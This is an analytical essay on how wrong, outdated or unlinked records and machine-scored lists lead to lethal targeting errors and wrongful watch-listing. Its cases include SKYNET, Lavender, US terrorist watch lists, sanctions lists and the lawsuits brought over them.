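Khan's figures for Iraq and Syria are lower, and they differ between the military's records and his own site visits. In the 216 cases that the military accepted as credible, it attributed only 4% to misidentification. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The military rarely spoke to survivors, so it would often have had no way to learn that the dead were not fighters. Lewis and a colleague had predicted this kind of undercount in a dissenting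 footnote to a 2018 Joint Staff study. Khan could not visit a random sample of sites, so the true share may be higher or lower than 17%.

None of these studies measures how much misidentification comes from bad records. Lewis wrote that misidentification often happened in self-defence, when troops saw behaviour that looked threatening, such as somebody digging beside a road. CNA gives similar examples, including girls cutting grass with sickles whom troops mistook for armed men. These were errors of live observation, as in Kabul. For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Lewis cites an independent assessment that pre-planned attacks were relatively good at avoiding civilian casualties and that the main worry was hurried strikes on leaders in cities. This evidence suggests that errors in stored records caused a minority of the harm in these wars.

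Khan's evidence from the later air war points the other way. At the sites she visited, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance. In January 2017, for example, a planned attack on a "foreign fighter headquarters" in Mosul hit three family homes and killed 16 people, while three Islamic State buildings down the street were untouched. It is hard to count the cases in which a record was old or wrong. The military's assessment forms have no separate boxes for specific factors, such as an outdated record, and the few fields for causes were mostly empty or redacted in the copies Khan obtained.

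### Four kinds of record error

The cases that did involve records fall into four groups, and each needs a different check.

| Kind of error | Examples | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when entered | The directorate's position in Belgrade; 14 of one aid group's 19 sites in Syria | Comparison with a source that did not supply the entry |
| Stale | The Chinese embassy's old address | A new look at the site, at fixed intervals or before a strike |
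| Correct but not connected | The Kunduz hospital; the 1997 report with the embassy's new address | A test of what the people who decide and fire can see |
| Correct but ignored | The warning in the Tabqa file; probably some of the Syrian hospitals | A rule that a warning stops the strike until a named officer has answered it |

One strike can involve several kinds of failure. The Belgrade strike involved a wrong position, an outdated address and a correct report that nobody had connected to the databases. If the anonymous accounts of the Minab strike are accurate, it involved an outdated label, an analyst's correct note in an unconnected tool, and warnings that commanders bypassed.

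Whether a record was "not connected" or "ignored" depends on what particular people knew, which is often the hardest thing to establish. If Russia never forwarded a clinic's coordinates to Damascus, a Syrian pilot who bombed it may not have had them. If the Israeli brigade had received the convoy's annex and left it unread, the plan would move from "not connected" to "ignored" in the table. The difference matters for blame because an officer who overrides a correct record has much less excuse than one who never saw it.

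The difference also matters for prevention. An auditor who compared records with the places they describe would find wrong or outdated entries, and would have corrected the embassy's address. That audit would not have prevented the Kunduz strike, because the hospital's entry was accurate and the gunship took off without it.

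## What happens when software writes the list?

People wrote the records behind the strikes in Belgrade, Tabqa and, as far as anyone knows, Minab. An investigator can in principle find whoever wrote such a record and ask what that person saw, but when software writes a list, there may be nobody to ask. Each entry is a prediction that someone resembles people already on a list, so its accuracy depends on who those people were and how close a resemblance the operators required.

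### Labels, scores and a threshold

Suppose a security service knows 200 members of an armed group and holds phone records for a city of one million. Analysts label the 200 as members and a random sample of other residents as non-members, although a few people in the sample may be members the service has not found. A program then looks for features (measurable traits such as frequent phone changes) that are more common among the 200 than in the sample. It combines these features into a score for each of the million residents. Everyone who scores above a chosen threshold goes on the list.

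Nobody in this process writes a rule such as "commands a fighting unit", but the labels still set the criteria for inclusion on the list. If 40 of the 200 are cooks and drivers whom analysts counted as members, the program will also look for people who use their phones like cooks and drivers. Lowering the threshold widens the definition of a member just as new wording would, but no lawyer has to approve the change, and the officer who makes it may be unable to state the new definition.

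### SKYNET and the couriers

In slides from June 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described an experiment of this kind. They wanted to find Al-Qaida couriers, who carry messages by hand so that leaders can stay off the phone. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces them.

The analysts believed that seven phones belonged to couriers, and they had records of about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. They described each phone by 80 features of its travel and calls. To test the program, they hid one of the seven phones at a time, trained the program on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the hidden one. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones chosen at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

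If the analysts accepted missing half of the couriers, their best early version wrongly marked 0.18% of ordinary phones. They then searched old intelligence reports for the word "courier", kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and added these to the training data. The rate of false alarms fell to 0.008%. Both rates sound tiny, but the population was very large:

55,000,000 × 0.18% = 99,000 false alarms

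55,000,000 × 0.008% = 4,400 false alarms

Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the better version would have flagged 50 of them and 4,400 other people, so about 1% of the people it flagged would have been couriers. For the earlier version, the figure would have been about one in 2,000. The better version's false-alarm rate of 0.008% is also uncertain, because it represents only eight of 100,000 test phones. Another random sample could easily have produced four or fourteen, which would mean between about 2,000 and 8,000 false alarms across Pakistan.

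Patrick Ball, a statistician who has testified at war crimes trials, told Ars Technica that the NSA's methods were "ridiculously optimistic". According to The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016), he objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test the program on, and suspected that the agency had used the same records for both. The slides show that the analysts hid each courier's records before testing, which partly addresses his suspicion. His objection about the small sample still holds, because a 50% miss rate measured on seven phones is very uncertain.

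The evidence for the claim in that headline is much weaker. Nothing in the slides shows that a SKYNET score led to a drone strike, and the analysts called their results preliminary. An agency would often rather follow a courier than kill him, since he may lead to someone more important, as one courier led to Osama bin Laden. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian also disputed the press accounts of the program.

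### Lavender

Israel's Lavender software system produced names of people to attack. The main account is Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the Gaza war spoke to Abraham anonymously. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same interviews, so the two reports are not independent.

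In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. This expanded the list from a few dozen people to tens of thousands. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it did not know who most of them were.

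Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, used Lavender to fill that gap. The software learned from the data of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The unit's commander had published a book describing a similar machine. The book's examples of incriminating features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though many civilians also change phones and addresses during a war.

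A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the label "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. The source worried that this would lead the software to mark other civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that officers also changed the threshold, and that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Commanders were shouting for more targets. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people, but the total changed with the definition of a Hamas operative, and the wider definitions included police officers and civil defence staff.

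### What the 90% figure measures

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that Lavender had marked about 90% of them correctly, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

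That estimate could easily be too low. Abraham reports that the sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A police officer could pass that test and still be a civilian. The 90% also applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. Suppose the list then had 20,000 names, 2,000 of them wrong, and military officers later lowered the threshold until it had 37,000. The 17,000 new people would all have lower scores. If 70% of them were right, the full list would include 7,100 wrong names, or 19%. Nobody has published either threshold.

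The 90% also depends on how common militants were in Gaza. If Lavender scored all 2.3 million residents and wrongly marked 3,700, its false alarm rate was about 0.16% of the people who did not belong on the list, close to the 0.18% of SKYNET's early version. With the same rate, a search for a hundred couriers in Pakistan would produce a list with almost no correct names. An army that tested such software in one place and used it where militants were rarer could therefore get a far worse list from the same program.

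### Twenty seconds a name

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. At that rate, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. The 20 reviewers imagined earlier, working ten hours a day, would finish in just over a day. At two hours a name, they would need about a year. Targeting every junior member was practical at that speed only because the software had built the cases.

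Reviewers used the 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. The check would catch an outdated ownership record if a militant's wife now used his phone, but would miss it if he had given the phone to his son or brother. B. said that phones passed on in this way caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

Critics later raised the same concern about pace at a Washington hearing in September 2026, warning that targeting could move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

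### The army's reply

The Israeli army rejects most of this. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians in each strike.

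Part of the army's reply is consistent with the officers' accounts, since the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Software can also propose names without producing a list of confirmed targets, and those names can still lead to strikes if reviewers approve nearly all of them.

The denial that the army uses AI to identify militants is harder to believe. In 2023, before the war, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and Abraham obtained the footage and slides. The officer, introduced as Colonel Yoav, described software that found dangerous people by their similarity to people on lists of known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He said that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing an earlier system, but the method matches the one the six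 officers described.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza, including software for choosing targets, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a September 2026 interview for the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the law of war.

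The legal problem differs from the one in Minab, where planners may have had no doubt about the building. An officer who used Lavender's list without further checks knew that about one name in ten was wrong, but not which names. Additional Protocol I, which Israel has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt is enough. The army could fairly argue that human analysts also make mistakes, perhaps in more than one case in ten. But officers are also accused of skipping checks they had time to make, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each attack.

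### How much harm came from wrong names?

Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 people it attacked. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped to save munitions. Another said that everyone marked by Lavender went into the army's tracking software a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades were already in Gaza. By April 2024, sources said, the army was no longer producing junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure.

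The tracking software, part of which was called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in each strike on a junior militant. One of them described a typical case as a single militant in a house with ten other people.

Suppose the army bombs ten such houses, and one of the ten names is wrong. If everyone inside dies, the strikes kill nine militants and 101 civilians. With a perfect list, the wrongly marked man and the ten people with him would have lived. The other 90 civilians would still have died, because they were at home with someone the army had correctly identified. In this example, the wrong name accounts for about one civilian death in nine. The rest follow from the decisions to put junior members on the list and to attack them at home.

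### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. The Israeli military has publicised the system and says it finds targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, many of which the military said it had selected with AI. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 finding that the system generates targets "almost automatically".

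The army has not explained how the Gospel selects buildings. A building has no phone habits to compare, so software needs other grounds for listing it. One is a link to a person, such as the address of a suspected militant. That link becomes outdated when the person moves, and the war displaced almost all of Gaza's population. Abraham's sources said that displacement and the destruction of homes had made the army's databases and house-finding software less reliable.

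Software may also list a site because of unusual activity there. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story about technology that armies already use, algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag twelve sites in a month, one of them a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. In a war, families shelter in schools and aid groups store food in empty halls, so much unusual activity is civilian. Change detection could have shown that the record for the school in Minab was out of date, but it can also put a food store on a target list.

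No published evidence supports the claim that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties. Shabibi also found no evidence that early US military AI reduced them in Somalia. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that the Gospel played only a limited role, but the reports about Lavender challenged that view.

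Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) goes further, arguing that the software gave mass bombing the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Part of his evidence concerns a cabinet meeting two days into the war, described in *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), a summary by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu. Herzi Halevi, then the army's chief of staff, said the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. When Halevi replied that those were the approved targets, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. The army then turned to its AI systems, and by day 35 it had announced 15,000 targets struck, or about 430 a day.

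If that exchange took place, the approved list was slowing the bombing, and software let the army bomb faster while keeping a list. It is less clear that AI made the destruction possible. A government that did not care about targets could have ordered its army to bomb without them, as air forces did long before AI. The software may have mattered more to the officers and lawyers who still wanted each strike to have a recorded reason.

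More testimony may be hard to get. According to Akram-Boshar's *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Israeli Soldiers in NAZA* (2026), Netanyahu ordered the investigation and prosecution in October 2026 of soldiers who appear in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor about the army's AI systems.

### The database of named militants

Another Israeli list allows a rough check on who died. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with Local Call and The Guardian, describes a classified database naming 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Sources said the names came from the groups' own documents, which the army had captured. The reporters obtained the totals but not the names, and could not verify the documents.

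By May 2025 the database recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named militants made up about 17% of the dead. The investigation estimated that the other 83% were civilians. That share rises to 86% if only the certain militant deaths are counted.

The sources said that the database probably undercounts dead militants, because it leaves out fighters the army could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group. The health ministry's total is probably too low as well, and a higher total would raise the civilian share. An older tally by the army's Southern Command put the militant dead at about 17,000. An intelligence source dismissed that number as a tall tale, but even if it were right, about 68% of the dead would be civilians.

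The army first gave the reporters a statement that did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later it called the figures incorrect, without saying what the correct ones were.

The 83% figure covers everyone killed in the war, including people who died beside a correctly identified militant and people killed by ground troops, so it does not measure Lavender's accuracy. The database lists more people than the 37,000 on Lavender's list, so the length of Lavender's list alone does not show that it was padded. The Guardian noted, however, that US and Israeli estimates before the war gave Hamas's military wing 25,000 to 30,000 members. Comparing the two lists name by name would be a better test of the 90% figure, provided that the captured documents were not also used to train Lavender. Nobody has published such a comparison.

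### Old lists inside new ones

Software that learns from existing lists can repeat their mistakes, and operators may not notice if they use the same lists to check its work. After the NSA's analysts ran their program on all 55 million phones, they counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the agency already had under surveillance. They found 21, where fewer than one would be expected by chance, and took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The overlap shows that the program tended to pick phones the agency already suspected, but unless those suspicions were sound, it is not evidence that the program found couriers.

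The phone that scored highest among those travelling between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. As a reporter, he had interviewed bin Laden and regularly met members of Al-Qaida and the Taliban. The Intercept (2015) reported that he was already listed in the US database of suspected terrorists and that the slide labelled him a member of Al-Qaida, which he denied. He arguably did move like a courier, as his score indicated, because a journalist who visits militants and carries away their tapes does much the same things. But a reviewer who looked him up to check the result would have found the government's own label and taken it as confirmation.

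Errors in the labels can also multiply. Suppose a training list of 1,000 militants includes 100 civil defence workers. The software marks 10,000 new people in the same proportions, 1,000 of them civil defence workers, and staff add them all to the list. The share of wrong entries stays at 10%, but the list now has 1,100 civilians instead of 100. If the reviewers also count civil defence workers as militants, they will mark all 1,100 as correct, and a sample check can show 100% accuracy. This is one way the lists could grow as Weber describes without anyone deciding to widen the criteria.

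Records of the dead could have a similar effect. An Israeli intelligence source who accompanied troops told +972 that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". One battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, although one of its officers said all but two had been unarmed. No report says such records were entered into Lavender. If an army did use them as training labels, its software would learn to classify the people its troops shoot as militants. The intelligence database guards against this by requiring a specific piece of intelligence for each militant it lists as certainly killed.

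### Language models

Unit 8200 has also been building a large language model, the kind of software that was added to Maven with Claude. The Guardian reported that the military first asked, unsuccessfully, to run ChatGPT on its secure systems, and that reservists who had worked at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft then joined the project. The army did not answer the newspaper's questions about how it stops such models from making errors and biases worse.

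There is less evidence that language models have proposed targets in combat. Most of it comes from the Iran war, and accounts differ on what Claude did inside Maven. Baker says language models had nothing to do with the targeting in Minab.

A language model could make the inclusion criteria harder to find than they were in Lavender. An officer might ask which men in a district have links to Hamas and get a list of names. The criteria would depend on the word "links", the files the model searched, and whatever it had learned about such links in training. Asking about "ties" or "contacts" instead might produce different names. An inspector with access to Lavender could rerun the scores at another threshold and see who joined or left the list. With a language model, the inspector would need the exact question, the files and the model version, and might still get a different answer.

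## How do people get onto watch lists and sanctions lists, and how do they get off?

The US government has written criteria for its terrorist watch list, while Lavender's training labels and threshold partly determined who went on its list. US agencies have to justify each name, a central office checks it, and travellers can complain. But officials rarely tell people whether they are on the list, and some people with wrong records have spent years in court to find out.

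### Who nominates, and on what evidence

The FBI's Threat Screening Center maintains the list, formally called the Terrorist Screening Dataset. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*, the process starts when staff at agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, known as nominators, identify people they suspect of involvement in terrorism. Most names linked to international terrorism go first into a larger classified database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment, which also holds the intelligence behind each entry. The National Counterterrorism Center runs that database and passes on the names that meet the standard for the watch list. The watch list contains little more than identifying details, so an officer who gets a match usually can't see why the person is listed.

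The standard for adding someone to the US terrorist watch list is "reasonable suspicion". Nominators must point to specific information which, with sensible inferences, suggests that a person is or has been knowingly involved in terrorism, or in preparing or aiding it. A hunch isn't enough, but under the 2013 edition of the official guidance, which leaked in 2014, staff did not need concrete facts. American police need the same level of suspicion to stop someone briefly in the street, but a watch-list record can last for years. The guidance also allows exceptions. For example, officials may list some foreign relatives of suspects for border and visa checks without suspecting them of anything.

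In the 2013 fiscal year, agencies submitted 468,749 nominations and the screening centre rejected about 1%, according to figures the government disclosed in a lawsuit. We can't tell from that rate alone whether the nominators were careful or the check was weak.

The list's size is also uncertain. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published a report on the watch lists on 23 January 2025. According to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, the board counted more than one million people, including about 6,000 Americans. Weber's figure was about two million, perhaps because it includes people who are only in the classified database.

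According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), state and local police check people against the terrorist watchlist during routine work such as traffic stops. If a driver may be on the list, the officer is told to call the screening centre, where staff work out whether the driver is the listed person. The call can catch a false match, but it does not test whether the listed person belongs on the list.

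### The no-fly list and the complaints process

The no-fly list is a much smaller part of the watch list, with a stricter test. Officials must reasonably suspect that the person poses a threat of one of these:

- terrorism against an aircraft
- domestic terrorism against the US homeland
- international terrorism against a US government facility abroad or the people who work there
- any other violent act of terrorism that the person is operationally capable of carrying out

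In 2016 the US government said that about 81,000 people were on its No Fly List, fewer than 1,000 of them US citizens or permanent residents. A separate "selectee" list is for people who may fly after extra screening.

Anyone who has trouble travelling can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme. Most people who complain are not on the watch list but have names that resemble a listed person's. The department can give them a number to enter when they book flights, so that airlines and officials can tell the two people apart. The process therefore deals fairly well with false matches.

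Redress is much weaker for people whose own record is wrong. For years the government would neither confirm nor deny that anyone was on the no-fly list. In 2014, a federal judge in Oregon ruled in a suit by 13 Americans that this violated their right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Since 2015, citizens and permanent residents who have been unable to board a flight can ask whether they are listed, get an unclassified summary of the reasons if officials think they can safely provide one, and reply to it. The head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. Foreigners, and Americans who can fly but face long questioning at every border crossing, still get a letter that does not reveal whether they are listed.

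The oversight board recommended several changes to improve the integrity of the lists, and Just Security's commentary argued that the findings called for an overhaul. Within days of the report's release, the Trump administration dismissed all three of the board's Democratic members (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). That left one member, too few for a quorum, so the board could no longer press for its recommendations.

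### How cartels changed the list

In February 2025 the State Department designated eight Latin American cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. According to Task & Purpose, a military news site, it had designated 18 groups in the decade before President Trump's return, and none after December 2021. The reasonable-suspicion standard stayed the same, but "terrorism" now covered many more people.

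The counterterrorism centre then added more than 21,000 cartel members and associates to its classified database in one month, according to *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* (2025), a press release from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Later that year ODNI (2025) put the number of "narco-terrorists" on the watch list at about 35,000.

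The Washington Times (2025) reported in November that monthly matches at the northern and southern borders had risen from several dozen to more than 950 in September, although 35,000 names would lengthen a list of a million by only about 3.5%. Most people on the older list live far from the US land borders and never approach them, whereas cartel members and their relatives live nearby and cross often. In June, The Washington Times had already described cartel family members who had "crossed previously without much fanfare" and now set off an alert. The FBI told the paper that the designations had made it possible to add cartel and gang members to the watch list, and called watchlisting "an effective tripwire".

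The Washington Examiner's *US on track to intercept 16 times as many suspected terrorists* projected more than 12,000 border encounters with listed people this year, 16 times as many as in any year under President Biden. Rodney Scott, who heads US Customs and Border Protection, said the rise was "not a surge in new threats" but the result of identifying dangerous people who had always been there. By his account, most of the increase comes from the new criteria. The annual total of "known or suspected terrorists" at the border can therefore no longer be compared with totals from earlier years.

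The quality of the new records depends partly on local police. Devdiscourse's *FBI Expands Terror Watch List Amid New Cartel and Gang Designations*, which relays a Reuters report, says that the FBI urged police departments to submit names linked to the cartels and gangs. Police gang files have been unreliable in the past. In 2016, California's state auditor found 42 people in the state's shared gang database whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police entered them. Nobody has shown that such records have reached the terrorist watch list, but outsiders have no way to check.

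### Domestic groups

US law lets the State Department designate foreign terrorist organisations, but Congress has never created an equivalent power for domestic ones. In September 2025 President Trump designated antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, a domestic terrorist organisation. He also signed a memorandum, NSPM-7, directing agencies to investigate organised political violence. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Failure to Protect* (2026), apparently the work of the committee's Democratic minority, calls the designation illegal. It also objects that the memorandum treats opinions, such as "anti-capitalism" and extreme views on migration, as common features of terrorism.

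A Justice Department memo of December 2025 told the FBI to "compile a list" of organisations that "may be engaged" in domestic terrorism, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump And The FBI Allegedly Putting Together a 'Naughty List'*. "May be" is a loose criterion. The list covers organisations, and its link to any watch list of people is poorly documented. The journalist Klippenstein, in *Trump’s NSPM-7 Alarms Law Firms While Congress Is Silent*, cites anonymous sources who said about 5,000 US citizens were on the FBI's domestic terrorism watch list and expected the number to double. No official figure confirms this.

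The Department of Homeland Security denies running a database of domestic terrorists. Klippenstein (2026), in *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort*, found a contractor's advertisement for an analyst who would nominate people for the watch list on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The advertisement is compatible with the denial because the FBI keeps the watch list. The Senate committee's report cites a letter in which ICE's then acting director also denied having such a database, but confirmed that ICE collects information on people it accuses of threatening or impeding officers, keeps it even if it makes no arrest, and can share it with other agencies.

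### Three lawsuits

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, tried to fly out of San Francisco in January 2005. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because she was on the no-fly list. An FBI agent had put her on it by mistake two months earlier. On the form, he was supposed to tick the lists she should not be on, but he ticked the ones she should be on. He learned of the error only in 2013, when lawyers questioned him for her lawsuit.

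The government conceded that Ibrahim posed no threat but fought the case for eight years and invoked state secrets. In 2014 Judge William Alsup ruled that it had denied her due process. Because agencies had copied the entry from one database to another, he ordered them to trace and correct every record that derived from it. The case established that a court can order such corrections when the government admits the mistake. It did not get her a visa to return, and it gives little guidance for cases in which the government still suspects the person.

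In *Elhady v. Kable*, Anas Elhady and 22 other US citizens challenged the wider watch list, complaining of repeated detention and searches at airports and borders. In 2019 a federal judge in Virginia held that the list violated due process, partly because the risk of error was high and listed people had no real chance to respond. An appeals court reversed in 2021. It reasoned that delays at the border did not take away the freedom to travel, and that the government had not damaged the plaintiffs' reputations because it did not make their status public.

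The appeals court left the criteria in place without deciding how accurate they were. Its argument about reputation is questionable, because the government had acknowledged sharing the list with more than 1,400 private organisations, including some universities and hospitals. The ruling binds federal courts in only five states.

In *FBI v. Fikre*, Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued the government in 2013 over his placement on the no-fly list. He says FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the list and offered to help remove him if he became an informant. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that this left the court nothing to decide. It promised not to relist him based on the information it then had.

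In March 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. The promise did not rule out relisting him for doing the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque, so the case could continue. The justices did not decide whether the original listing was lawful. Before *Fikre*, officials could hope to avoid a ruling on a weak record by deleting it after the listed person got a lawyer.

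### Sanctions lists and the Kadi judgments

Sanctions lists are public because banks need to know whose accounts to freeze, so a listed person at least knows whom to challenge. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main list. In August 2026 it listed Palestine Action, a British protest group, and two other organisations as terrorist networks (Mizell, 2026, *Trump administration designates three far-left groups as violent terrorist networks*). A listed group can petition OFAC for removal and then go to court, but judges defer heavily to the Treasury and may read classified evidence that the group never sees.

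When the United Nations began its Al-Qaida sanctions list, which now also covers Islamic State, any state could propose a name, and a committee of the Security Council's 15 members added it if none objected. Removal also needed all 15 to agree, so any one of them could keep someone on the list indefinitely.

The UN added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him. It accepted that UN members must carry out Security Council decisions, but held that EU measures still had to respect basic rights, including the right to be heard and to have a court review the case.

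The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze in place. He challenged it again, and in 2013 the same court ruled that at least one of the stated reasons must be specific enough to answer and have a solid factual basis. If the authorities will not show the judges supporting evidence, the judges must decide on what they have. The court found one of the allegations against Kadi too vague, and the authorities had produced nothing to support the others after he denied them in detail.

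The litigation pushed the Security Council to change its procedure. In 2009 it created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who collects information from governments, meets the listed person and reports to the committee. Since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. Most petitions that have completed the process have ended in removal. Kadi was removed this way in October 2012, before the last court judgment in his case.

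The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, so an accurate record from 2001 may no longer justify it if the person has since changed. The US redress process has no comparable outside reviewer. The main weaknesses of the UN model are that governments can decline to share their intelligence and that the Ombudsperson covers only this one list. People on other UN sanctions lists can send a request through an office that only passes it to governments.

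### When a similar name is enough

Banks and shops have to find listed people among their customers, usually by name. Exact comparison misses too much, since people misspell names and transliterate them in different ways. Fuzzy matching allows for this by scoring how alike two names are. A common method counts the fewest single-letter changes that turn one name into the other and divides by the length of the longer name:

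similarity = 1 − (letter changes ÷ letters in the longer name)

"Cortez" becomes "Cortes" with one change in six letters, a similarity of 83%. "Mohammed" becomes "Muhammad" with two changes in eight, or 75%. A threshold of 80% would match the two different surnames but miss the two spellings of the same name. Lowering it to 75% would match both spellings and many more unrelated people. Other scoring methods handle these examples better, but a name alone can't distinguish two people who share it.

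The credit agency TransUnion sold a service that compared customers' first and last names with OFAC's list and ignored their dates of birth. It flagged Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, because the list included Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. A jury found against the company, and an appeals court upheld the verdict on liability in 2010.

The following year a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a credit check showed an alert that his name matched one on the OFAC list. The list contained two men called Sergio Ramirez, but both had a second surname and a middle name different from his. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose credit files had carried such alerts over seven months.

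A second identifier would have prevented most of these errors. Suppose 1,000 customers share a name with someone on the list, and their years of birth are spread evenly over 50 years. Checking the year of birth would rule out all but about 20 of them. But lists often lack a reliable date of birth, and then a person has to compare other details.

The jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that most of the group could not sue in federal court. Only 1,853 of them could, because TransUnion had sent reports on them to businesses, which harmed their reputations. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the company had not passed it on. The majority compared this to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a drawer.

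That reasoning makes it hard to correct lists through private lawsuits before they do damage. An error in an unused record looks harmless until somebody relies on it, as happened with the Chinese embassy's old address in Belgrade.

### A watch list with its rules in statute

A 2018 European Union regulation sets the rules for a new watch list in the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), under which visitors who don't need a visa must apply online before they travel. The EU planned to start ETIAS in late 2026. The list may include people suspected of terrorist or other serious crimes, and people for whom there are factual indications or reasonable grounds to believe that they will commit such crimes.

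Those criteria are not obviously narrower than the American ones, and they cover more kinds of crime. The two systems differ in the duties that come with an entry. Before adding someone, a member state or Europol, the EU's police agency, must decide whether the information is adequate, accurate and important enough. It must also estimate how many more applications officials would have to check by hand, which makes it consider false matches in advance. Whoever made the entry must review it at least once a year and delete it if the reasons no longer hold.

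A match sends the application to national officials rather than triggering an automatic refusal. Applicants who are refused can appeal in the courts of the country that refused them. How well this works will depend on whether the yearly review involves new information or is only a sign-off, and there is no experience yet to judge it by.

### The list behind the boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 US forces attacked a boat off Venezuela and killed 11 people whom Trump accused of smuggling drugs for a terrorist group. By 30 November 2026 the military had disclosed 73 such strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific. AP counts at least 246 dead and UPI at least 249, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The campaign's legality is still in dispute, as Ceder (2026) notes in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns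 persist*.

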